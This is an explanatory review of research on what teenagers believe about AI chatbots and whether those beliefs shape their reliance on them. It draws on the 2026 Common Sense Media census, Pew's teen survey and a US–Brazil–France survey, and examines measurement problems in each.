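# What teenagers believe about AI chatbots, and whether those beliefs affect how they rely on them

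## Mental models, trust and reliance: the ideas the studies use

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are computer programs that answer typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Teenagers use them for homework, advice and company, and their beliefs about a chatbot may affect how much they rely on it. Researchers in psychology, education and computing who study this connection use several terms, especially "trust" and "reliance", in a narrower sense than in everyday speech.

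AI companions are products, such as Replika and Character.AI, that exist mainly for ongoing personal conversation. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) also counts a general chatbot as a companion when a young person uses it to talk about their day or share feelings. By that broad definition, roughly three quarters of Americans aged 13 to 17 have used an AI companion.

### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

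These chatbots run on large language models, which are statistical models of text. A company first trains the model on a vast collection of writing until it produces text that resembles the collection. The company then adjusts the model to answer questions helpfully and make fewer errors. The model typically builds a reply piece by piece, choosing each piece according to how probable it is given the conversation so far.

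Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why this process produces confident falsehoods even when the training text contains no errors. A model learns spelling well because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the analysis predicts that after its first stage of training a model will give false dates for at least a fifth of birthdays. In May 2025 the researchers asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's own birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates, each of which looked just like a correct one.

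The second stage of training has not fixed this. Most tests that developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) identifies another source of error in the human ratings that developers train models on, because raters prefer answers that agree with them.

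Kalai and colleagues caution against attributing all these errors to "autocomplete". People also produce one word at a time when they speak, and the researchers attribute the errors to fitting a model to the patterns of language, whatever method it uses to produce words. This matters for teaching because a student who has learned that a chatbot "only predicts the next word" has a fair description of the mechanism but still doesn't know which of its answers are false.

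### What a person can believe about a chatbot

A mental model is a person's working idea of what a system is, how it produces its output and what to expect of it. The term comes from cognitive psychology. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, describe how people build these models by using a system, starting from what they already know, and then act on them. Their example is a programmer who wrongly believes that an AI coding tool cannot read the files on an exclusion list, and so unknowingly sends secrets to an outside company.

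Researchers also complain, with reason, that the field uses the idea of a mental model loosely. Some use the term "folk theory" for much the same thing. They also measure it differently. Some interview people, some ask them to draw the system or explain it as if teaching it, and others set comprehension questions or ask for predictions. Each method rests on a different assumption about what a mental model is, so their results may not match. For example, a teenager might tick "no" beside "chatbots have feelings", then tell an interviewer that the chatbot is a good listener who never gets tired of her, and believe both answers.

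There are four kinds of belief to distinguish. A chatbot's self-description (what it says or implies about itself) can relate to any of them. The examples in the table are illustrations, not survey items.

| Belief about | What a teenager might think | Matching self-description |
|---|---|---|
| The system's nature | "It's a program", "It understands me" | Statements of what it is: "I'm an AI, not a person" |
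| Its accuracy | "It's usually right", "It makes up sources" | Statements of ability and limits: "I may be wrong, so check this" |
| Its feelings or care | "It likes talking to me" | Statements of feeling or commitment: "I care about you" |
| Its owner's aims | "The company wants me to stay online" | Statements of origin and purpose: who runs it, what happens to the chat |

One kind of belief about a chatbot does not determine the others. Someone may be sure that a chatbot is a machine and trust its arithmetic for that reason. But beliefs about what a chatbot is can affect how a person interprets its errors. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises a study by Rapp and colleagues, which found that users with a background in computing, or long experience of chatbots, saw a nonsensical reply as a fault and carried on, whereas novices saw it as the model's own act and found it uncanny.

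Anthropomorphism means attributing human feelings, thoughts or intentions to something that is not human. It spans two rows of the table. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based* (2026) separates attributions of thinking and understanding from attributions of empathy and care. This distinction matters because believing that a chatbot understands algebra would lead to different mistakes than believing that it is fond of you.

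Beliefs about the owner receive the least attention of the four. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Park and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people about how they pictured the companies and data flows around chatbots. Participants had a simpler picture of services like ChatGPT, where outside firms' tools connect to the chatbot, than of Google's Gemini, which is part of Google's own set of products. They also trusted services like ChatGPT more and worried about them less, but this doesn't show that they had looked into those services more closely.

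AI literacy means knowing how AI systems work and being able to use and judge them. Some researchers test it. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) includes an item on whether AI answers can sound fluent but be incorrect. Others have people rate themselves, as Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did with Chinese middle-school students in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*. Their interviews suggested that the students overrated their own literacy, so a correlation with "AI literacy" may be a correlation with confidence. Wording also affects what questions about anthropomorphism measure. In the 2026 study, children were asked whether they sometimes treat chatbots "as if" they had human feelings or thoughts, and a child can truthfully agree without believing that chatbots have them.

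Much of what a chatbot conveys about itself is implicit. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) repeats a list of humanlike cues that includes a name, the word "I", small talk, self-disclosure and the dots that signal typing. Kim and colleagues contrast two conversational styles that combine such cues differently. In the relational style, a chatbot expresses warmth and commitment in the first person, such as "I'm always here to listen". In the transparent style, it states that it is not human and keeps to an informational tone. In both styles, the model produces sentences about the chatbot by the same process as sentences about history or chemistry, so their truth depends on how the company trained and instructed the model.

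### Trust, reliance and twenty answers

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is behavior, which here means acting on a chatbot's output or turning to it to meet a need. Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments on AI advice in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and stress the difference. A person may distrust a system but have to use it anyway, or may trust it highly because it agrees with them. People also rely on AI to save time, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. A tired student with an essay due may copy a chatbot's answer without trusting it much.

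In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation in their behavior. Trust questionnaires also combine beliefs that are better measured separately. The scale that Qiu and colleagues gave to teenagers has one item on whether chatbots perform their role well and another on whether they act in the user's best interest, so two teenagers with the same total score may hold opposite views on both.

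High reliance is not a fault in itself. Appropriate reliance means accepting a chatbot's help when it is good and rejecting or checking it when it is not. Overreliance includes accepting wrong or harmful output, and underreliance means rejecting or avoiding help that would have been good. Suppose a chatbot gives 20 answers to a homework sheet, 16 right and 4 wrong. Student A accepts all 20. Student B accepts 15 of the right answers and 1 of the wrong ones. She corrects the other 3 wrong answers but replaces the remaining right answer with a mistake of her own.

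| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Right answers rejected (underreliance) | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Final score | 16 of 20, or 80% | 18 of 20, or 90% |

Both students may believe, correctly, that the chatbot is usually right. But that belief gives every answer on the sheet the same 80% chance of being right, so it doesn't help them choose which four to check. Student B rejected four answers, and three of them were wrong. If she had picked four at random, an average of 0.8 would have been wrong, and even checking those four perfectly would have raised the expected score only to 84%. A student who would get fewer than 16 right alone, has no time to check and cannot tell which answers are more likely to be wrong should expect the best score from accepting all 20. To do better,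 a student needs beliefs about where the chatbot tends to fail (on obscure dates, say) or enough knowledge of the subject to notice when an answer looks wrong.

Telling right advice from wrong seems to be hard. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong AI advice 40.0% of the time when it came without an explanation and 37.7% of the time when it came with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At either rate, a student would accept two or three of the four wrong answers. This research has mostly studied adults, however. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis review, 20 used lay people or paid online workers, often on tasks in which they had no stake.

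A final score also doesn't show how a student reached it. If Student B had already worked out 12 of the 15 right answers she accepted, she relied on the chatbot for only three. Most experimenters therefore ask for an answer first, show the advice, and then let the person change the answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts responses by whether people who were right at first kept their answer after bad advice, and whether people who were wrong changed theirs after good advice. Surveys of teenagers rarely record a first answer, so their results can't be sorted this way.

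The score also doesn't measure learning. If the chatbot had been right all 20 times, Student A would have accepted no errors but might have learned nothing. Cognitive offloading means giving a tool the thinking one would otherwise do oneself. It can be harmless, as when an engineer uses a calculator, but the purpose of homework is to make students think. Overreliance in the wider sense includes using a chatbot in a way that replaces that thinking.

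### When there is no right answer

When a 15-year-old asks a chatbot whether to forgive a friend, nobody can mark the reply right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging such use by its outcomes, meaning whether the person achieved what they wanted and whether their well-being held up, checked weeks later if necessary. They also distinguish a single misjudged act of reliance from a settled pattern of using the chatbot in place of one's own judgment or other people. Researchers usually study this pattern by measuring dependence, which is self-reported practical or emotional difficulty in doing without a chatbot.

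Without correct answers to check against, researchers can judge a teenager's reliance on a chatbot by three observable things. The first is whether talking with the chatbot replaces talking with friends and family rather than adding to it. The second is whether the teenager becomes distressed when the chatbot is unavailable. The third and most serious is where the teenager turns in a crisis, because a person in danger needs someone who can come in person. Hours of use are a poor substitute for any of these, because an isolated teenager and a sociable one may spend the same amount of time with a chatbot.

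The features that make a chatbot appealing can also make it risky. Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, followed 24 adults who used AI for emotional support at least weekly. All 24 gave convenience as a reason, and many valued that the chatbot was always available. The participants had nuanced mental models, yet the chatbots' personalised and positive language seemed to discourage them from keeping in mind that they were talking to a machine. This is a problem for any plan that depends on users knowing the facts, because people can know something without thinking of it during a conversation.

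### Why people treat responsive machines as social

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford argued that people apply to computers the social rules they apply to one another, an idea known as "computers are social actors". In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) had 56 undergraduates rank twelve items by their value for surviving in a desert, exchange views with a computer, and rank them again. The experimenters told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer. Those students saw the computer as more like themselves, thought its information better, and moved their rankings closer to its suggestions, although it gave everyone the same information. Calling the student and computer the "blue team" had no effect on its own. The researchers believed that people behave this way even though they know a machine does not warrant it.

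If that is right, telling teenagers that a chatbot is a machine may correct a belief they never held and leave their behaviour unchanged. But a later replication did not support the theory. In an early experiment, people rated a computer more kindly when they typed the rating into that same computer than when they used another one (5.6 against 4.5, with ten participants in each group). Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 participants and got 5.7 in both groups. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to new technology and stop as it becomes familiar, but allows that participants today may assume all computers are connected and so may have been polite to both. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* replies that chatbots are still new and give far richer social cues than a desktop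 computer. The replication used a machine that called itself "this computer" and never "I", so it does not settle whether people respond socially to chatbots. If Heyselaar is right about novelty, teenagers who grow up with chatbots should come to treat them less socially than their parents do.

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, address a different matter, the attribution of a human mind, and try to say when people will make it. Their theory names three factors:

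- **Elicited agent knowledge.** People know most about being human, so they reach for that knowledge when something unfamiliar acts. Abercrombie, Curry and colleagues (2023), in *Mirages*, draw out the consequence that anthropomorphism may be a default which further knowledge corrects, and that this may be why it is strongest in childhood.
- **Effectance motivation.** People want to understand and predict what is around them, and imagining a mind helps. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, report five studies in which raising this motive, for instance by making a thing seem unpredictable, increased anthropomorphism.
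- **Sociality motivation.** People who lack connection look for it elsewhere. In an experiment that *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes, people who heard that they were the type to end up alone ascribed more mind to artificial agents.

The theory makes no single prediction about the effect of experience. Learning how chatbots work should weaken the default, but *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026) cites evidence that more frequent users of text chatbots see them as more humanlike. Using a chatbot is evidently not the same as knowing how it works. The social motive is harder for education to address, because a lesson on language models supplies facts, and a lack of facts is not why a lonely teenager sees the chatbot as a friend.

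### What each kind of study can show

A single survey can show that teenagers who believe a chatbot cares about them confide in it more, but not that the belief causes them to confide in it instead of in a friend. The belief may have led to the confiding, months of confiding may have produced the belief, or loneliness may have produced both, as the theory of Epley and colleagues would suggest. Statistical adjustment helps only with factors the researchers measured. Qiu and colleagues' survey of 153 students has this limit, and its outcome is trust rather than anything the students did.

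In a follow-up study, researchers question the same people again. Suppose teenagers who held the belief in September and those who didn't confided equally then, but the believers confided more by March. The later confiding cannot have caused the earlier belief. Loneliness could still have caused both, though, and falling out with a friend in October could explain the rise in confiding if it affected the believers more.

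Experimenters remove these rival explanations by assigning people to conditions at random, so that the groups differ on average only in what the experimenter changed. What an experiment can show therefore depends on exactly what it changed. Nass and colleagues changed what students believed about their tie to a computer, and this changed how far the students followed it. That is the closest the early work comes to showing that a belief causes reliance. But being evaluated together with the computer also gave students a practical reason to agree with it, and the study measured only whether they conformed, not whether conforming was wise. The longitudinal study of companion chatbots assigned chatbot use at random and examined anthropomorphism as a link between use and social effects. It did not assign anthropomorphism, so that link is open to the same doubts as a survey finding. Kim and colleagues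 varied the chatbot's style under controlled conditions, but their adolescents only read and rated transcripts, so the study did not observe reliance itself. The most important outcome is whom a teenager tells in a crisis. No ethical experiment can create a crisis to test this, so the evidence will have to come from surveys, follow-up studies and teenagers' own accounts.

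## The 2026 Common Sense census: beliefs about truth, responsibility and understanding

In March 2026, Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, surveyed a national sample of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 about how they use AI and what they think it can do. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) calls this sample survey a census. It includes questions about both beliefs and dependence, so it should show whether the two are related.

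The survey firm SSRS ran the survey online from 18 to 26 March, with 1,154 children answering in English and 50 in Spanish. It reached the children through parents who belong to its standing panel, and weighted the results to match the US population of that age. The margin of error for the whole sample is plus or minus 3.8 percentage points, which accounts only for random sampling error. The response rate was about 4%, counting everyone who declined at any stage from joining the panel to finishing the questionnaire. Weighting can correct for a shortage of parents with little schooling, but not for whatever makes some parents more willing than others to let a survey firm question their child.

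The 2026 Common Sense census began by defining AI for the children as a computer program that learns from a lot of information and can answer questions, create things and help with tasks. Its examples included ChatGPT, the summaries above Google's search results, image generators and the writing assistant Grammarly. By this broad definition, 86% of the children used AI, and 24% used it daily. Only 67% had ever used a chatbot, so some of the "AI users" in the results are children who read search summaries.

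### Three statements, true or false

The children judged three statements about AI.

| Statement | True | False | Don't know | Answer counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI "can tell the difference" between what is true and what is false. | 42% | 35% | 23% | False |
| "AI is responsible for the things it says." | 40% | 32% | 28% | False |
| Chatbots may use people's messages for training or improving AI. | 71% | 9% | 20% | True |

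Few respondents were certain. They could answer "definitely" or "probably", and only 10% said the statement about truth was definitely false. Most were right about training, but only 24% said that statement was "definitely true".

Among the children who gave an answer on truth, 45% chose "false", fewer than the 50% expected from guessing. On responsibility it was 44%. More of these children held the opposite view than held the one Common Sense Media counts as correct, so the low scores do not come only from children who had never thought about the matter. Part of the reason may be that people in doubt tend to agree with survey statements. Agreeing earned a point on training and lost one on truth and responsibility. SSRS could have measured this tendency by giving half the children a reversed statement, such as "AI often cannot tell what is true". This tendency can't be the whole explanation,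 because the children agreed far more often about training than about the other two.

The results for these statements combine all nine year groups. Four of the nine are younger than 13, so there is no figure for teenagers alone.

### Is "false" the right answer?

Common Sense Media says that its correct answers reflect the current consensus on what AI systems can do. Its press release (2026) reported that only a third of children know AI cannot "reliably" distinguish fact from fiction, but the children never saw the word "reliably", which changes the claim considerably. A chatbot of 2026 will correctly say that the Sun doesn't go round the Earth, and will sort most of a page of school-level claims into true and false. Many can search the web before they answer. Chatbots can therefore tell true from false in the ordinary sense of the words, but they can't do it every time, and their false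 answers look much like their true ones, as Kalai and colleagues found when they asked a model for a birthday.

*When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) comes close to testing the statement directly. It compares how people and three chatbots judged 28 statements about autism, a subject on which myths are common. On average, the chatbots were wrong 44.8% of the time and the people 36.2%. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, the best of the three, so we can't infer much from these error rates about the chatbots a teenager would use today. But the people made mistakes too, and on some statements the chatbots were closer to expert opinion than they were. If occasional failure is enough to make "AI can tell true from false" a false statement, it is also false that people can.

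A teenager who answers "true" might therefore mean several things. She may think that AI never gets facts wrong, a mistake that could lose her marks or worse. She may think only that it is usually right, which is a fair belief for most homework questions. Or she may think that it looks things up. In *From Efficiency to Meaning* (2026), a study of how adolescents imagine using AI to manage their health, a boy called Brian supposed that AI "looks on the Internet to gather information, right?" The researchers treat this as a misunderstanding. A language model on its own does produce text without looking anything up, but a search summary starts from web pages, and the census definition of AI includes search summaries. More seriously, many of the adolescents did not seem to know that a model can invent the links it gives.

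"False" is no easier to interpret, because a student who understands how language models go wrong would choose it, and so would one who distrusts everything on a screen. Common Sense Media would score both as correct, yet the second student is likely to reject good help, which is underreliance. SSRS tested the questionnaire beforehand in interviews with six children, recruited through friends and families, and then clarified some of the wording. Six interviews are enough to catch a confusing instruction, but too few to establish how children from 9 to 17 understand an abstract claim about truth.

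Questions that offer reasons with their answers avoid some of this trouble. The test in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* includes a question on whether a language model can explain the last question that the child's English teacher mentioned in class. Two answers begin with "yes" and two with "no", and each gives a reason. The best answer is "no", because neither the model's training data nor the prompt contains a record of what the teacher said. The other "no" claims that models learn only from mathematics problems, so a general distrust of computers would not lead a child to choose the best answer over that one.

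The statement about responsibility is also ambiguous. "Responsible" can mean that the AI produced the words, which is true, or that it deserves the blame for them, which is presumably what Common Sense Media had in mind. A 12-year-old who has handed in a chatbot's mistake may just mean that it wasn't his fault. That last meaning could matter for reliance, because a student who thinks the blame lies elsewhere has less reason to check. The census has no follow-up question to distinguish the three meanings. Common Sense Media nonetheless concludes that many children "over-trust that AI will always be right and moral", although neither statement was about AI always being right or about its being moral.

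### Children who say they know "a lot"

Before responding to the three statements, the children rated their knowledge of how AI works. Some 21% said they knew "a lot", 68% "a little" and 12% nothing. Those who said "a lot" did only slightly better than children overall. On truth, 37% of them gave the answer counted as correct, compared with 35% of all children, and on responsibility 38% did, compared with 32%.

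The figures for all children include the confident ones, so it is fairer to compare the confident children with the rest, whose figures work out to about 34% on truth and 30% on responsibility. The confident group has roughly 250 children, so its margin of error is about eight points. The gap on truth could easily be due to chance, and the gap on responsibility could be too. Saying "a lot" therefore barely predicts a child's answer about truth, and at best weakly predicts the answer about responsibility.

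One likely reason is that children judge their knowledge by how much they use AI. Among daily users, 40% said they knew a lot. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day learns things like which requests work and how to get a longer answer, but can learn all of this without knowing why its replies are sometimes wrong. Boys were more likely than girls to say they knew a lot (25% against 15%), but were no more likely to judge the statements correctly.

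But flaws in the test can also weaken the link between self-ratings and scores. A 16-year-old who knows a lot about chatbots, including that hers checks the web, might have good reasons to answer "true" to the question about truth and still be marked wrong. The published figures also don't show how often the confident group was wrong rather than unsure, because "don't know" is scored the same as a wrong answer. If confident children say "don't know" less often, as seems likely, more of them must have given wrong answers than the comparison of correct answers suggests.

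*Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), a summary of research by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, also compares teenagers' confidence with their performance. It reports that 52% of teenagers felt confident that they could recognise AI-generated content, but a quarter of those confident teenagers could not pick out an AI-generated image when tested. This test is clearer than the American one, because an image either came from an AI or did not, but it is also narrower, because it covers pictures and not what chatbots get wrong. Without the success rate of the unconfident teenagers, we can't tell whether confidence predicted performance.

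Smaller studies suggest the same. Qiu and colleagues' Chinese interviewees seemed to overrate their knowledge, and *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is about the mismatch between self-reports and objective measures. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) also examined behaviour. School students rated their own grasp of AI and their awareness of their own thinking, then used a chatbot in a science task. The ratings predicted neither how they managed their use of the chatbot nor how well they did. A workshop beforehand changed students' behaviour more clearly than their self-ratings. The researchers caution that one of their questionnaires was about awareness of one's thinking in general, not about chatbots, which may be why it predicted so little.

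This limits what can be learned from the other large American survey of the period. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, questioned 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 between 25 September and 9 October 2025, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. Under the heading of AI literacy, it reports how much teenagers had heard about chatbots and how confident they were in using them. Of all teenagers, 56% had heard a lot and 39% a little. Of those who used chatbots, 41% were extremely or very confident. Pew asked no questions with a right answer, so a teenager who believed everything a chatbot said could appear highly literate.

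Pew did ask about ability in another part of its questionnaire, and teenagers' answers there look less credulous than in the census. They compared today's AI with people who do six tasks for a living. On hiring, 47% thought AI would do worse and 15% thought it would do better. On medical diagnosis, 38% said worse and 22% better, with a quarter unsure. Teaching a skill was the only task on which more teenagers favoured AI (34%) than people (26%). The comparison with a professional gives each question a standard that "can tell the difference" lacks, though researchers can't score these answers as right or wrong either. A teenager who thinks AI is worse than a doctor at diagnosis may still believe its medical advice.

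Teaching might narrow the gap between confidence and knowledge, but many children have had little of it. In the census, 51% said their school or a teacher had told them that year how to judge whether information from AI is accurate. In a later Common Sense Media survey of teenagers, *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking*, only 27% said a teacher had ever talked with them about what AI is and how it works. Common Sense Media could have compared the census answers on truth between children who had been told about accuracy and those who had not, but it did not publish that comparison.

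### The measure of dependence

For dependence, Common Sense Media counted how many of three answers each AI user gave:

- It would be "very hard" or "somewhat hard" to stop using AI for a month.
- The child agrees, strongly or somewhat, that starting or finishing homework is difficult when AI is unavailable.
- The child agrees, strongly or somewhat, that "Sometimes I feel that AI understands me better than most people do."

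| AI users | Gave at least one of the three answers |
|---|---|
| All | 29% |
| Aged 9 to 12 | 25% |
| Aged 13 to 15 | 28% |
| Aged 16 to 17 | 36% |
| Use AI daily | 52% |
| Weekly | 25% |
| Monthly | 19% |
| Less than once a month | 10% |

Children had to give only one of the three answers to be counted in the headline figure of 29%. That figure combines the 17% who gave one answer, the 8% who gave two and the 4% who gave all three, so more than half of the children counted gave only one. The rise with age may be largely due to more frequent use rather than age itself, because 30% of the oldest group use AI daily, compared with 17% of the youngest.

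A month without AI would be hard for 20% of users, though very hard for only 4%. Among daily users, the figures are 42% and 11%. Some of this difficulty is surely practical, since people miss any tool more if they use it every day, and the census also counts search summaries and Grammarly as AI. When Common Sense Media asked a different sample of 1,211 children to name the one platform they couldn't live without, just 4% chose ChatGPT, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). Among teenagers, 32% chose YouTube. Each child could name only one platform, so many who chose another might also have found ChatGPT hard to give up.

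The homework statement applied to 16% of those who use AI for schoolwork and 28% of those who use it for schoolwork every day. A child who finds it hard to start homework with or without AI can truthfully agree with it, so agreement may reflect trouble with homework that was there before the chatbot. Children who struggle to stay focused on assignments are also more likely to use AI for schoolwork at least weekly (56%, against 45% of the others). Most AI users (77%), including 65% of daily users, said that they usually try to solve a question themselves before turning to AI.

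### "AI understands me better than most people do"

Among all AI users, 11% agreed that they sometimes feel better understood by AI, as did 19% of daily users. The widest gap was between children who have talked with AI about their feelings or personal problems (25% agreed) and users who never have (3%). The first group makes up 37% of users but more than four fifths of those who agreed.

A single survey cannot show whether children confide in AI because they feel understood, or feel understood because they have confided. Trouble with other people may also lead to both. Among users who find it very or pretty hard to make friends, 48% have discussed their feelings with AI and 22% feel it understands them better than most people do, compared with 31% and 8% of those who have no difficulty making friends.

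The statement is also hard to interpret because it compares AI with "most people". An isolated boy may agree because he thinks people understand him badly, even if he doesn't think highly of the chatbot. "I feel" is also weaker than "I think", so he may agree while knowing that a program doesn't understand him the way a friend does.

Children can feel understood by AI without relying on it in place of people. Given the choice, 56% of all the children would talk first to a trusted adult about their feelings or personal problems, 32% to a friend and 5% to a chatbot. The 11% of users who feel better understood by AI make up 9% to 10% of all the children, so even if everyone who would choose a chatbot first belonged to that group, nearly half of the group would not choose it first. Unhappier children are more likely to choose a chatbot first: 16% of those who rated their happiness at 6 or lower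 out of 10 would do so, compared with 2% of those who rated it at 9 or 10.

The share of children who report confiding in AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. In McClain and colleagues' survey, 18% of teenage chatbot users had used one to "get emotional support or advice". Less than six months later, 39% of AI users aged 13 to 15 in the census, and 48% of those aged 16 to 17, had used AI for "discussing your feelings or personal problems". Use may have grown, but probably not by that much. Complaining to ChatGPT about a brother counts as discussing a personal problem, but few teenagers would call it getting emotional support. If the census had used Pew's narrower wording, it might well have found that more than 25% of those who confide in AI feel understood.

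### Whether the beliefs go with dependence

Common Sense Media doesn't compare the answers on truth, responsibility and training with the measure of dependence. It breaks those answers down by self-rated knowledge and by sex, but not by age or frequency of use, and the supplementary tables leave them out. The published totals don't show whether the beliefs and dependence are related. Suppose 42% of AI users think AI can tell true from false, the same share as among all children. The totals would be the same whether all or none of the 29% who gave a sign of dependence held that belief.

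Anyone with the individual answers will have to split up the dependence measure before comparing groups. Feeling that AI understands you better than most people is a belief about the chatbot, but the measure also counts it as a sign of dependence. The 11% of users who agreed are therefore all "dependent" by definition. Among the other 89%, about a fifth count as dependent because they gave one of the other two answers. This gap would appear even if feeling understood had nothing to do with difficulty going without AI. To avoid this problem, researchers can treat feeling understood only as a belief and test whether it predicts the answers about homework and about a month without AI.

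The statement about truth has a milder form of the same problem. A child who is enthusiastic about AI, or who tends to agree with statements in general, may answer "true" and also agree that AI understands her. Here too it would be safer to use the other two questions, and to compare children of the same age who use AI equally often.

Even if a link remained after all that, it wouldn't show whether the belief or the dependence came first. Common Sense Media plans to repeat the study every year with new groups of children. Later rounds can therefore show whether fewer children think AI can tell true from false and whether more would find it hard to stop using it, but not whether a child who held that belief in 2026 had become more dependent by 2027.

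## Tool or friend: a survey of teenagers in the United States, Brazil and France

At the end of 2025, the Digital Wellness Lab, a research group at Boston Children's Hospital, asked teenagers in the United States, Brazil and France whether a chatbot seems to them more like a machine or more like a person. The Common Sense census asked American children what AI can do, but did not ask this question. *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026) reports the teenagers' answers and how often they check a chatbot's information against other sources.

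The researchers surveyed 13- to 17-year-olds who had used a chatbot at least once, online between 13 November and 31 December. They give the total as roughly 2,850, but their national samples (1,010 in the US, 928 in Brazil and 1,076 in France) add up to 3,014. The teenagers belonged to the network of a survey company, Alchemer, whose members agree in advance to receive surveys and earn rewards for completing them. The sample was not random, so the results have no true margin of error, and differences between the countries may partly reflect what kinds of people join such panels in each. In Brazil, 56% went to private school and 58% lived in a major capital, so the sample probably describes well-off city teenagers better than Brazilian teenagers overall. Parents in Brazil and France had to consent first, while the American teenagers consented for themselves.

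Google, which makes Gemini, sponsored the study. In the questionnaire, which the Digital Wellness Lab has published, the researchers told participants that Google had also paid Bickham for consulting. The lab says its investigators design, analyse and report its research independently.

### How they describe the chatbot they use

Each teenager rated one chatbot on five-point scales between opposite words, such as "cold" and "warm". The survey software picked the chatbot at random from those the teenager used at least once a week.

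| | US | Brazil | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| More machine-like | 46% | 33% | 48% |
| Neither | 14% | 12% | 15% |
| More human-like | 40% | 54% | 37% |
| Logical | 79% | 75% | 77% |
| Accurate | 75% | 79% | 72% |
| Warm | 68% | 80% | 74% |
| Non-judgmental | 75% | 47% | 80% |
| Agree that chatbots "can serve as a friend" | 38% | 48% | 21% |

The last row is about chatbots in general, not the one the teenager rated. These values come from the charts and match what Bickham and colleagues write about them to within about a point. (The shares of American boys and girls who think a chatbot can be a friend, 46% and 33%, imply an average of 39% or 40%, not 38%.) The report is less consistent elsewhere, giving the share of Brazilians who agree that AI helps them realise their creative vision as 84% in the summary and 74% in the chart.

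Every row except the last covers only teenagers who used a chatbot at least weekly. This excludes the largest share of the sample in France, where 54% used any chatbot that often, compared with 68% in the US and 77% in Brazil. The French teenagers left out may think less of chatbots.

Many teenagers see no conflict between "warm" and "machine-like". In France 74% chose the first and 48% the second, so at least 22% must have chosen both. "Warm" may describe only the tone of the replies, and "human-like" may mean only that the chatbot writes as a person would. Among Americans who used chatbots daily, 46% agreed with the more direct statement "I think of [AI chatbot] as a real person", as did 18% of less frequent users. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 29% of recent users. In France the same calculation gives about 16%, less than half the share who called their chatbot human-like.

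Even 29% is startling, and there is some reason to doubt it. In this survey, 30% of the Americans said that they often or almost always use chatbots to express their thoughts and feelings. In the Pew survey by McClain and colleagues a few weeks earlier, only 18% of teenage chatbot users had ever used one for emotional support or advice. The wording explains part of the gap, because this survey's question counted venting. Heavier use does not seem to explain the rest. Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field AI Emotional Support* (2026) reports that Pew found 64% of American teenagers used chatbots and three in ten used them daily. That means nearly half of the users in Pew's survey were daily users, compared with 36% in this one. Paid volunteers may be unusual or agree too readily, although the researchers disqualified anyone who failed their attention checks and screened out patterned and nonsensical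 answers.

### Brazil has the most human-like chatbots and the most checking

In the countries where more teenagers see chatbots as human-like, more of them also say they check a chatbot's information. Brazilian teenagers find chatbots the most human-like, and 50% of them said they often or almost always check the information against other sources. In the US 44% said so, and in France, where the fewest called their chatbot human-like, 26% did. This is the opposite of what we would expect if teenagers relied on chatbots mainly because they saw them as something like a person and trusted them as they would a friend. Brazilian teenagers also use chatbots the most (46% daily, against 36% in the US and 20% in France), and 70% call them moderately or very important in their daily lives.

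So it explains little to say that teenagers who see a chatbot as a person rely on it uncritically. Either that is wrong or some other factor outweighs the effect.

Teaching may help explain why far fewer French than American teenagers check chatbots' answers. In Brazil, 75% of teenagers had received some guidance on identifying or verifying AI-generated content, compared with 64% in the US and 40% in France. Bickham and colleagues suggest that this may be related to the French result, though they acknowledge that many other factors could be involved. But a lesson on spotting AI-generated pictures wouldn't necessarily teach teenagers to check the dates a chatbot gives them. The amount of research teenagers do with chatbots is a weaker explanation, since similar shares of French and American teenagers do it frequently (66% and 61%).

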